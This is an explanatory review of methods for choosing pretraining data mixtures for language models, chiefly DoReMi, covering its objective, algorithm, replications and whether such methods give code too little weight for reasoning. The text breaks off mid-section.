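# Optimising the mixture of pretraining data, and whether it undervalues code for reasoning

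## Domains, sampling weights and the choice of what to optimise

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. The first stage of building one is pretraining, in which the network predicts each token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After every batch, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

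Pretraining text comes from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A domain is a group of documents that developers treat as one unit when sampling. Most developers define domains by source, such as GitHub or Wikipedia, and some by topic. A domain's weight is its share of the training tokens, and the mixture is the full list of weights, which sum to 1. Researchers have recently published automatic methods for choosing the mixture. Some, such as DoReMi, use small models to choose it, without using the tasks on which people will judge the finished model. These methods often put most of the weight on web text and little on code. If code also improves reasoning on problems unrelated to programming, giving it too little weight would make the model worse at those problems.

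### How sampling works

Suppose a developer has enough compute to train a model on 100 billion tokens and draws them from three domains, with sampling weights of 0.6 for web text, 0.3 for books and 0.1 for code. The training program selects each passage by picking a domain at random with those probabilities, then picking a passage at random from that domain. By the end, the model has trained on about 60 billion tokens of web text, 30 billion of books and 10 billion of code.

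The weights don't depend on how much text each domain holds. If there are 600 billion tokens of web text, the run uses a tenth of them. If there are only 5 billion tokens of code, the run goes through all of them twice (two epochs). Because the token budget is fixed, raising code's weight to 0.2 takes 10 billion tokens away from web text or books, so the change is worthwhile only if the added code helps more than the text it displaces.

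To measure how well a model has learned a domain, developers test it on text they kept out of training. They average the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. This average is called the log-perplexity, or the loss, and lower is better. Its exponential is the perplexity. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Raw values differ a great deal between domains. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), models with a billion parameters reached a perplexity below 3 on GitHub code and about 15 on books, because code is much more regular.

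Loss values also depend on how a model's tokeniser splits the text, so many researchers convert the loss to bits-per-byte (BPB). They divide it by ln 2 to get bits per token, then multiply by the number of tokens per byte. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 0.293 tokens per byte for its dataset with GPT-2's tokeniser. At that rate, a perplexity of 8, which is 3 bits per token, is about 0.88 bits per byte.

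### The Pile and the simple rules

That dataset, The Pile, is often used to test mixing methods. Gao and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, assembled 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 domains and set the weights by judgement. They repeated the sources they thought higher in quality, with three passes over Wikipedia and two over arXiv papers and the medical articles of PubMed Central. GitHub code and pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, got one pass. As a result, GitHub makes up 11.5% of the raw bytes but only 7.6% of the mixture, while PubMed Central, which is slightly smaller, makes up 14.4% of the mixture. In explaining why they included GitHub, they mentioned the hope of better results on code-related tasks but not reasoning in general.

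These percentages depend on whether the data is counted in bytes or tokens. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) counts tokens, and puts GitHub at 4.3% of the default mixture and Wikipedia at 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for Wikipedia by bytes.

Other developers apply a formula. Uniform sampling gives every domain the same weight. Proportional sampling follows the natural distribution, in which each domain's weight matches its size, so that no domain repeats more often than another. Temperature sampling covers the ground between the two. If pᵢ is domain i's share of all the text, its weight becomes

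qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

When the temperature T is 1, this is proportional sampling, and as T grows, the weights approach uniform. At T = 2, natural shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

The rule is most common in multilingual training, where the amount of text varies widely between languages. mC4, a web collection covering about a hundred languages, has 70 times as much English as Chinese. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculate that T = 3.33, the setting of Google's mT5 model, cuts the ratio to 3.4. It also makes the smallest languages repeat more than 100 times in a run of a trillion tokens, which makes memorisation more likely. Their own rule keeps the weights as even as possible while capping the number of passes over each language's data. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) compared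 the same family of rules for mixing tasks rather than pretraining domains. Equal shares did badly, and T = 2 did best in most cases.

All of these formulas depend only on size, so a gigabyte of spam counts for as much as a gigabyte of proofs. They are still hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that most optimisation methods find weights that do only slightly better than uniform sampling, and sometimes worse.

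### The problem in two levels

Write k for the list of weights and θ(k) for the parameters a model ends up with after training on the mixture k. The aim is to find

k* = argmin over k of L_val(θ(k))

where L_val is a loss on validation data, which the model does not train on. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe this as a bilevel problem, since one minimisation sits inside another. The outer one searches over mixtures. The inner one is pretraining itself, which produces θ(k) by minimising the training loss on whatever mixture the outer search proposes.

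Nobody can solve it directly at full size, because each value of L_val(θ(k)) requires a complete training run. According to *DoReMi*, Xie's blog post on the method, one such run, for Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, took two months on more than 6,000 chips and cost about 10 million dollars. There are also too many candidate mixtures to try: if weights move in steps of 10%, three domains allow 66 mixtures and The Pile's 22 domains allow some 44 million. The usual way to avoid such a search is gradient descent on L_val, but here the gradient has to be computed through every step of the inner training.

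Researchers therefore train proxy models, small models used only to find a good mixture for the large main model. Belenki and colleagues used proxies with 280 million parameters and 5 billion training tokens to choose mixtures for models with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. This approach depends on mixtures keeping roughly the same ranking as models grow. Chen and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. They argue, for example, that regular material such as code and mathematics speeds up learning when the token budget is small but helps less as the budget grows, when varied web text may matter more. If so, short proxy runs would tend to give code too much weight, which is the opposite of the usual complaint.

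### What goes into the validation loss

The formula does not specify L_val, and the choice of L_val largely determines which mixture is optimal. Many methods average the loss over held-out text from all the training domains. Some use the loss on a single domain, such as web text. DoReMi targets the domain where the proxy model's loss most exceeds a reference model's. Others use the loss on the text of benchmark questions and answers, or the benchmark scores themselves.

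An invented example shows how much these choices can differ. Mixture A has the weights used above, and mixture B shifts some of the weight on web text and books to code.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (web, books, code) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Loss on web text | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Loss on books | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Loss on code | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average loss | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning problems solved | 30% | 36% |

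A and B have the same average loss, so minimising average loss doesn't favour either. A is better if the objective is loss on web text, and B is better if it is performance on the reasoning problems.

Real models behave in a similar way, though code does not come out ahead. Belenki and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on different mixtures of SlimPajama, a dataset with seven domains, and tested them on ten tasks, mostly question answering, reading comprehension and common sense.

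| How the weights were chosen | Average perplexity on the seven domains | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 8.45 | 37.0 |
| DML, an earlier prediction method | 8.48 | 35.3 |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the domains | 8.04 | 35.2 |
| Lowest predicted loss on the text of other tasks | 10.44 | 38.2 |

The first two mixtures have almost the same perplexity, but their task scores differ by 1.7 points. The mixture with the best average perplexity has the lowest task score, and the one with by far the worst perplexity has the highest of the four. The gaps in task score are modest, and every model scores close to chance on a couple of the two-choice tasks, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. But average loss over the domains was clearly a poor predictor of performance on these tasks.

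In the same experiments, mixtures with lower loss on web text tended to have better task scores (a rank correlation of about 0.75), whereas those with lower loss on GitHub tended to have slightly worse ones (about −0.34). Tokens used for code could not be used for web text, which supplies the kind of knowledge the ten tasks reward, and none of the tasks tests programming or mathematics. Including tasks in L_val raises the weight of code only if code improves performance on those tasks.

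Loss is still a good surrogate for task performance when comparing two sizes of model trained on one mixture, but it is a weaker one for comparing different mixtures, as mixing methods do. Work by Gadre and colleagues, cited in the *Rethinking Data Mixture* survey, supports using loss, since it found that perplexity predicted average task performance well as models and datasets grew. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted validation loss against loss on the correct answers of benchmarks for more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models in training). Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve whatever their size, and even a switch to a very different architecture hardly moved them, but changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve.

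Which dataset looks better can depend on the validation text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on C4, a web corpus, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. At a given validation loss, RedPajama looked better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, when the validation text was C4, but C4 looked better when the validation text was code in 100 programming languages. One reason for such mismatches, according to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), is that an average loss weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others to a given ability.

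### Tuning on tasks, and the objection to it

Before DoReMi, some of the largest projects chose their weights by task performance. For *GLaM*, a Google language model, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) set the weights according to how each source performed in a smaller model, with a check against over-sampling small sources such as Wikipedia. Filtered web pages, with 143 billion tokens, got 42% of the mixture, while news, with 650 billion, got 2%. So a mixture tuned on tasks can also give web text a large weight. This one could hardly have favoured code, since the list of sources has no code domain. The evaluation would not have revealed that gap either, because it used the tasks on which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was tested but left out the arithmetic problems. According to Xie and colleagues, PaLM's weights were also tuned on downstream tasks.

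Xie and colleagues raise two objections to the practice. The first is the compute it requires, since a proper search may mean training "potentially thousands" of models. GLaM's procedure, as Du and colleagues describe it, seems to need much less. But scoring each source on its own doesn't measure transfer, the improvement on one domain or task that comes from training on another, and the argument for code depends entirely on transfer.

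The second objection is that the weights overfit to the chosen tasks, raising the scores that developers watch while unmeasured abilities get worse. A 2025 study from Apple, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, partly supports this objection. It selected individual web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, which is similar to choosing domain weights but finer-grained. Models whose data matched the ten evaluation benchmarks did best on those ten but had weaker broader capabilities. When the researchers matched the data to 39 other, more varied benchmarks, the models still equalled or beat strong baselines on the original ten. Belenki and colleagues similarly guarded against overfitting in the task-based mixture in the table above by choosing its weights on one set of tasks and testing on another. The harm seems to come more from choosing too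 narrow a set of tasks than from optimising for tasks at all, and the task-targeted methods of 2025 and 2026 build on that.

Leaving tasks out avoids this kind of overfitting, but the mixture still depends on what L_val measures. When L_val is an average loss over domains, code gains weight only by lowering the loss on held-out text, whether in its own domain or another. If code also improves a model's reasoning in ways that barely affect that average, the optimiser will not give it more weight for doing so, and leaving tasks out may lead to too little code.

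## How DoReMi computes domain weights, and what its experiments found

Xie and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University designed DoReMi (Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization) to find a mixture that helps a model perform well in every domain.

### The objective

Xie and colleagues explain in their blog post that minimising the loss on whichever domain has the highest loss fails to produce good performance in every domain, because it would give the most weight to the noisiest text. Every domain has an irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove. If a model's loss is 2.8 on books and 1.2 on code, books would get more weight, even if the model has already learned all it can from them.

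DoReMi compares the proxy model with a reference model of the same size that has already trained on some starting mixture. The excess loss is the proxy's loss on a text minus the reference model's loss on it. It is high when the reference model predicts the text well and the proxy doesn't yet, so the proxy still has something to learn. It is low when the text is too noisy for either model to predict, or so easy that the proxy has already learned it.

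The objective is

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ · (1/Nᵢ) Σ_{x in Dᵢ} [ℓ_θ(x) − ℓ_ref(x)]

Here α is the list of domain weights, θ is the proxy's parameters, Dᵢ is the text of domain i and Nᵢ is the number of tokens in that text. ℓ_θ(x) and ℓ_ref(x) are the negative log-probabilities of a passage x under the proxy and the reference model. For a fixed proxy, the maximum occurs when all the weight is on the domain with the largest excess loss, so training the proxy to minimise that maximum means reducing its largest excess loss.

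Both halves of the excess loss are necessary. Xie and colleagues tested each half alone with 280-million-parameter models on The Pile. The default weights gave an average log-perplexity of 2.32, and full DoReMi gave 2.13. Using only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains, gave 2.62. Using only the reference model's loss, with the sign reversed to favour the easiest domains, gave 4.18. Neither version improved any domain.

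DoReMi optimises the objective with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on the least favourable of several possible data distributions. In Group DRO, these distributions are mixtures of known groups, which here are the domains. Researchers normally use Group DRO to produce a robust model, but DoReMi discards the model and keeps the domain weights.

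### The algorithm

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train the reference model on a starting mixture, the reference weights. For The Pile, these are the dataset's default weights.
2. Start a new proxy model of the same size, with equal weights on all domains. At each training step, draw a batch in which every domain is equally likely, whatever the reference weights are.
3. Compute the excess loss of every token in the batch, replace negative values with zero, and average the results within each domain. Call the average for domain i λᵢ.
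4. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(ηλᵢ), where η is the step size, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1 again. Then smooth them: multiply each by 1 − c and add c/K, where K is the number of domains.
5. Update the proxy's parameters, using the new weights to scale each domain's contribution to the loss. Return to step 2 with the next batch, keeping the current weights, until training ends.
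6. Average the weights over all training steps. Train the main model on data sampled with these averages.

Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1 and the smoothing parameter c to 0.001 in all their experiments, and did not tune either value extensively. With The Pile's 22 domains, this smoothing keeps every weight at or above about 0.000045.

Step 3 clips negative values to zero because Group DRO needs non-negative losses. It clips each token separately, so the computed quantity differs from the one in the objective. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.4 lower on the next. The true average difference is zero, but the clipped average is 0.2. A domain can therefore gain weight even when the two models are equally good at it overall, if their losses differ on individual tokens.

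Here is one update with three domains, ignoring the smoothing:

| | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Excess loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Multiplier, exp(excess loss) | 1.350 | 1.105 | 1.051 |
| Weight after one update | 0.385 | 0.315 | 0.300 |
| Weight after ten identical updates | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In practice the updates vary. As domain A's weight grows, the proxy learns more from A, so its excess loss there should fall. The other domains' weights can then rise relative to A's.

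The weights can change quickly because the multipliers compound. If one domain's excess loss stays 0.1 above another's for just 100 steps of a 200,000-step run, the ratio between their weights grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is enough to take a domain from the minimum weight to nearly all of the weight. The measurements are also noisy, since a batch of 512 passages has only about 23 from each of The Pile's domains. The final weights are averages of values that may vary widely during the run.

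### Results on The Pile

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters for 200,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. The baseline used The Pile's default weights, and the others used DoReMi weights from proxies of four sizes. Finding the weights with the 280-million-parameter proxy took 8% as much compute as training the main model.

The DoReMi paper tests the models on five tasks, giving one worked example in each prompt and counting only exact matches as correct. TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions and WebQuestions contain factual questions. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension, and LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage.

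| | Default weights | 70M proxy | 150M proxy | 280M proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 20.10 | 26.20 | 20.59 | 29.19 | 22.55 |
| NaturalQuestions | 4.35 | 5.10 | 6.26 | 7.73 | 6.01 |
| SQuADv2 | 44.43 | 40.99 | 46.53 | 51.89 | 42.22 |
| TriviaQA | 24.55 | 26.30 | 30.01 | 34.86 | 32.25 |
| WebQuestions | 6.74 | 6.99 | 9.15 | 9.15 | 8.71 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 20.03 | 21.11 | 22.51 | 26.56 | 22.35 |
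| Average log-perplexity | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.54 |

With domain weights from the 280M proxy, average accuracy rose from 20.03% to 26.56%. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, 2.6 times faster. Its log-perplexity was lower in all 22 domains, including those whose weights had decreased. Xie and colleagues suggest that very regular and very noisy domains need few samples, while training on the domains in between helps with every domain.

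The 6.5-point gain that people usually quote depends on the size of the proxy. The other three proxies gave gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points, and two of them lowered SQuADv2 scores. A developer with a new dataset could not know in advance which size would work best, and finding out this way means training several main models, which is the expense that proxies are supposed to avoid.

### The weights

The table lists half of The Pile's domains, including all the large ones discussed below. Pile-CC comes from Common Crawl, and OpenWebText2 consists of web pages linked from Reddit. StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming, and DM Mathematics is a set of computer-generated exercises.

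| Domain | Default | DoReMi, 280M proxy | DoReMi, 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 0.112 | 0.606 | 0.120 |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.329 |
| Wikipedia | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| Books3 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.074 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| PubMed Abstracts | 0.085 | 0.011 | 0.146 |
| PubMed Central | 0.107 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| GitHub | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| StackExchange | 0.093 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
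| ArXiv | 0.105 | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

With the 280M proxy, the two web domains grow from 24% of the mixture to 71%. GitHub's share falls by more than half, which reduces the code in a run of this length from about 4.5 billion tokens to 1.9 billion. DoReMi also cuts other technical text. ArXiv and PubMed Central lose more than 95% of their weight, and GitHub, StackExchange, ArXiv and DM Mathematics together shrink from 26% of the mixture to 4%.

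The 1B proxy gives a very different mixture from the 280M proxy. Pile-CC stays close to its default weight, OpenWebText2 gets the most weight, and PubMed Abstracts gets 13 times as much as with the smaller proxy. Switching from one DoReMi mixture to the other would move 57% of the training tokens to different domains, about as much as switching from the default weights to the 280M mixture (58%). Less than half of that 57% is a trade between two kinds of web text. Xie and colleagues understate the difference when they describe the two patterns as similar apart from which web domain comes first. They suggest that there may be several local optima.

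Both mixtures have more web text and less code than the default. With the 1B proxy, the two web domains get 45% and GitHub gets 1.3%. The direction of the change in code's weight is therefore more stable than the exact weights, at least on this dataset and with this reference mixture.

The optimiser may be part of the problem with the 1B proxy. At that size, the proxy's average log-perplexity was 2.02, worse than the 1.87 of an ordinary model trained on the default weights, whereas the 280M proxy beat its baseline on 19 of the 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how the proxy and main models use the weights. The proxy trains on equal amounts of text from every domain and rescales the loss, while the main model trains on more text from the domains with more weight.

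Although the 1B proxy performed poorly, it still produced useful domain weights. When Xie and colleagues used them to train a main model of the same size, it beat the baseline on 19 of the 22 domains and reached the baseline's accuracy more than twice as fast. Across four sizes from 280 million to 1 billion parameters, with the proxy always as large as the main model, DoReMi improved about 18 domains on average. It reduced average log-perplexity by 0.19 at 280 million parameters but by only 0.02 to 0.04 at the other three sizes.

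### Repeated rounds on the GLaM data

Since the reference model affects the weights, Xie and colleagues also ran DoReMi several times, using the weights from each round as the reference weights for the next. They stopped when no weight changed by more than 0.001. On the GLaM dataset, whose mixture Google had tuned using task performance, the process started from uniform weights and took three rounds.

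| Domain | Round 1 | Rounds 2 and 3 | Tuned on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Conversations | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Forums | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| News | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first round's weights gave an 8-billion-parameter model about the same task accuracy as uniform sampling. The second round's weights matched the accuracy of the task-tuned mixture, even though that mixture had been tuned on tasks from the evaluation. This is the best evidence that a method can come close to a task-tuned mixture without using tasks. It can't show whether DoReMi gives code too little weight, because the table has no code domain.

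The second round did not help at every size. For main models with 280 million parameters, its weights gave slightly lower accuracy than the first round's.

### What other groups found when they re-ran it

Changing the tokeniser can be enough to undo DoReMi's advantage. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of The Pile. With the published DoReMi weights, average perplexity was 0.7% worse than with the default weights. Xie's team had computed those weights with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while Albalak and colleagues used one of about 50,000. Weights recomputed for the smaller vocabulary made perplexity 2.6% better than the default. Nobody had established why the tokeniser matters so much. Among the four mixing methods compared, DoReMi with the recomputed weights was best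 on only three of the 22 domains.

The number of training steps also matters. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, a paper that proposes a rival method, ran DoReMi on the seven domains of SlimPajama with small models trained for either 10,000 or 50,000 steps. The two sets of weights differed by 0.08 per domain on average, which is large when the average weight is 0.14. They then trained models with 684 million parameters on each mixture and measured perplexity:

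| Domain | Uniform weights | DoReMi, 10,000 steps | DoReMi, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| StackExchange | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| ArXiv | 8.1 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Wikipedia | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Books | 45.0 | 50.6 | 42.6 |
| Common Crawl | 45.9 | 46.5 | 41.1 |
| C4 (filtered web text) | 49.1 | 56.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 16.5 | 17.2 | 16.1 |

The shorter run did worse than uniform weights on average, and the longer one did better. The longer run improved on web text, books and Wikipedia but got worse on GitHub, StackExchange and ArXiv, whereas the gains in the original experiment came without losses in other domains.

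Fan and colleagues also criticise DoReMi's objective. A developer usually wants a low average loss, but DoReMi trains the proxy to match a reference model, so its weights depend on how good that model is in each domain. *AutoScale* (2024) supports this concern. Its experiments ran the official DoReMi code on 120-million-parameter models with two sets of domain weights for the reference model, one uniform and one copied from Meta's LLaMA models. Both the choice of reference weights and the number of training steps had a large effect on the resulting weights, and there was no clear way to tell which result was best. The reference weights would be expected to matter, because more text from a domain should lower the reference model's loss there and leave the proxy with a larger gap to close.

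Fan and colleagues saw the weights swing sharply during training, as did Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. Yuan and colleagues, who also propose a competing method, attribute the swings to noisy losses in a run that sees most text only once, and argue that stable weights may require going through most of the data. In the original experiments, Xie and colleagues plotted a moving average of the weights, which changed quickly during the first 50,000 steps and then settled. Averaging hides short swings, so the two findings are compatible. The early changes also explain why a short run gives different weights from a long one.

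DoReMi's advantage also depends on the baseline. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the natural distribution on The Pile, using DoReMi weights computed for the paper's tokeniser. With 1.3 billion parameters, the natural distribution averaged 58.5% on seven tasks and DoReMi 57.5%. With 124 million parameters, the figures were 46.3% and 45.5%, and The Pile's default weights scored 45.4%. The gaps are small, but they suggest that some of DoReMi's original gain came from comparing it with weak hand-picked weights. The natural distribution takes almost no computation, while the paper cites an estimate of 760 GPU hours for one round of DoReMi's proxy training.

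Other comparisons favour DoReMi, but only slightly. Nanotron's *doremi-llama-2.5b-optimized-weights*, a 2.5-billion-parameter model produced with a re-implementation of Xie and colleagues' algorithm, had a lower average test loss than a model trained on the natural distribution, and a lower loss in 15 of The Pile's 22 domains. The developer recommends DoReMi for finding a quick starting point, but in earlier experiments it had only matched a good existing mixture. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi lowered the overall log-perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on SlimPajama from 3.409 with natural proportions to 3.358.

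Lower perplexity did not always bring better task scores. *AutoScale* tested DoReMi weights, taken from Fan and colleagues, on models with 774 million parameters. After 3 billion tokens, the DoReMi model had about the same average perplexity as a model trained with uniform weights on 30% more tokens. But it had the lowest average task score of the six mixtures tested, 44.8% compared with 45.1% for uniform weights.

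### The evidence on code and reasoning

The five tasks in the original evaluation test factual knowledge, reading and word prediction, and none involves programming or mathematics. The largest gains were on TriviaQA and LAMBADA. If DoReMi's mixture made a model worse at solving multi-step problems, these scores would probably not show it.

Most of the later comparisons have the same gap. Jiang and colleagues used common-sense, science and reading tasks. Fan and colleagues included LogiQA, a set of logic problems, but every model scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Albalak and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as did *DataFlex*, and the models in both studies also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. *SampleMix* (2025) removed GitHub from its comparison, rescaled the remaining DoReMi weights and left the mixing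 of code to future research.

The strongest evidence for DoReMi is its loss on code. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, log-perplexity on GitHub fell from 1.65 to 1.42, even though the model trained on less than half as much code. StackExchange, ArXiv and DM Mathematics improved by similar amounts, although their shares of the training data were cut much more. Taken at face value, these results mean the extra web text more than made up for the lost technical text.

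There is reason to be cautious about these numbers, however, because the reported log-perplexities are almost the same in every domain, at 1.58 to 1.71 for the baseline and 1.35 to 1.46 for DoReMi. Log-perplexity normally differs far more between novels, source code and generated arithmetic. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, for example, the uniform-weight model's log-perplexity was about 1.4 on GitHub and 3.9 on C4. A different tokeniser changes these values, but it is hard to see how it could make them nearly equal across 22 domains. Fan and colleagues also found that performance on GitHub got worse with the longer DoReMi run. *AutoScale*, using Fan and colleagues' weights, reports a GitHub perplexity of 6.7, compared with 5.8 for the uniform mixture with 30% more tokens. The claim that a model can learn code better from less of it therefore rests mainly on one experiment with unusual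 loss values.

Even a reliable improvement on GitHub would not show what happens to reasoning outside programming. A more direct test comes from *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), which measures loss on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. It compares two DoReMi mixtures, labelled proportional and uniform, with the sampling used for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The other benchmarks are ARC (school science questions), MMLU and Flores (translation). At the largest training budget, the losses were:

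| Mixture | ARC | MMLU | Flores | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, proportional | 1.48 | 1.51 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| DoReMi, uniform | 1.96 | 1.77 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 |
| OLMo's sampling | 1.40 | 1.45 | 2.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 |

The uniform version of DoReMi did far worse than the others on everything, which again suggests that its results depend heavily on the setup. The proportional version came close to OLMo's sampling on science questions, general knowledge and translation, but was clearly behind on mathematics and programming. More training narrowed the gap on MBPP from 0.58 at the smallest budget to 0.18 at the largest, but left the gap on MATH at about 0.3. We would expect this pattern if DoReMi undervalued technical text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the mixtures differ in other domains too, and a shortage of mathematical text could produce the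 same gap on MATH.

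## Why these objectives favour web text: the theoretical argument

DoReMi lowered the weights of 13 of The Pile's 22 domains, yet the main model's reported loss fell in all 22. Xie and colleagues offer a hypothesis, based on entropy, for how loss can fall in a domain that has lost most of its data. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows the domain perfectly.

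Text with very low entropy nearly always continues in the same way, so a model should need few samples to learn it. In text with very high entropy, almost any token could come next. An untrained model already gives every token about the same probability, so it starts close to the correct distribution and has little left to learn. The mixture can therefore include fewer samples from both kinds of domain with little effect on what the model learns. A model can learn more from domains with medium entropy, and what it learns there may transfer to the others. On this account, code has low entropy and varied web text has medium entropy.

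### The lemma

Xie and colleagues support part of this with a small statistical model. Each domain is a unigram distribution, which means that it produces tokens independently, with fixed probabilities and no context. Write p(x) for the true probability of token x. The learner sees n tokens from the domain, counts c(x) occurrences of x, and estimates

p̂(x) = (λ(x) + c(x)) / (n + s)

Here λ(x) is a pseudo-count that represents the learner's prior guess, and s is the sum of the pseudo-counts. With no data, the estimate is the prior guess, λ(x)/s.

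The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. The count c(x) has variance n·p(x)(1 − p(x)), so the variances of the estimates add up to nH/(n + s)², where H = Σ p(x)(1 − p(x)). On average, the estimate misses p(x) by s(λ(x)/s − p(x))/(n + s). Squaring these misses and adding them gives s²Δ/(n + s)², where Δ = Σ (p(x) − λ(x)/s)². Together,

parameter error = (nH + s²Δ) / (n + s)²

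H is the difficulty of the domain. It is zero if the same token always appears and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Δ is the error of the prior guess.

The worked example has three domains and three tokens. The prior guess is one third for each token, with s = 1.

| | Predictable domain | Middle domain | Noisy domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | always the same token | 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | one third for each token |
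| Difficulty H | 0 | 0.46 | 0.667 |
| Prior error Δ | 0.667 | 0.207 | 0 |
| Error with 10 samples from each | 0.0055 | 0.0397 | 0.0551 |
| Error with 10, 20 and 0 samples | 0.0055 | 0.0213 | 0 |

With 10 samples, for instance, the middle domain's error is (10 × 0.46 + 0.207)/11² = 0.0397. Moving the noisy domain's samples to the middle domain nearly halves this error. It also removes the noisy domain's error, because the prior guess there was exactly right and sampling could only make the estimate worse. The predictable domain is unchanged. No other division of the 30 samples gives a lower total error.

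Xie and colleagues also ran a version of DoReMi on these three domains with 500 samples. It returned weights of 0.39, 0.61 and 0, and the resulting model had lower perplexity on all three domains than a model trained with uniform sampling.

### How far a unigram model can support a claim about transformers

The example proves that changing the weights can help some domains without hurting any. It is much less informative about code and web text, because each toy domain has its own parameters, so training on one cannot affect another. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their example leaves out transfer. The lemma therefore doesn't support the idea that web text improves every other domain.

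The account of noisy text doesn't carry over well either. It applies only to text so random that an untrained model predicts it almost as well as possible. In the SlimPajama experiments by Fan and colleagues, the vocabulary had 50,304 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of 50,304. Their uniformly trained model had a perplexity of 49 on its hardest domain, so no domain in that dataset resembles the noisy one in the toy example.

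The result for the predictable domain depends on the error measure. Doubling its samples from 10 to 20 cuts the squared error to about a quarter but only halves the excess log-perplexity, from 0.063 to 0.032. Language models train on log-perplexity, so predictable text needs more samples than the lemma suggests. In the simulation, DoReMi raised the predictable domain's weight from 0.33 to 0.39. If code were the real-world counterpart of that domain, its weight should have risen too, but on The Pile it fell by more than half.

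A more basic problem is that a unigram domain with zero entropy is just one token repeated, which a model can learn at once, whereas real text can have zero entropy and still be hard to learn. The product of two five-digit numbers is fully determined by the question, but a model may need a great many examples before it can work one out. Much of what matters in code is like this, such as the value of a variable after a loop. Entropy sets the lowest loss a model can reach, but we can't infer from it how many samples the model needs to get there.

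It is also doubtful that web text has middling entropy. In the same SlimPajama experiments, web text and books had perplexities of 45 to 49, while the other domains ranged from 4 on GitHub to 12 on Wikipedia. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of entropy because it also includes what the model has failed to learn, but by this measure web text is among the highest-entropy domains. The Pile results can't resolve the question, because the reported losses are almost the same in every domain.

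### Transfer that DoReMi's update leaves out

Another argument, which doesn't depend on entropy, is that DoReMi doesn't account for whether training on a domain helps with anything else. It raises a domain's weight when the proxy model lags behind the reference model on that domain.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, make this precise (they are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote the 2026 survey). They describe several mixing methods with one equation, which predicts how the loss on domain i changes over the next stretch of training:

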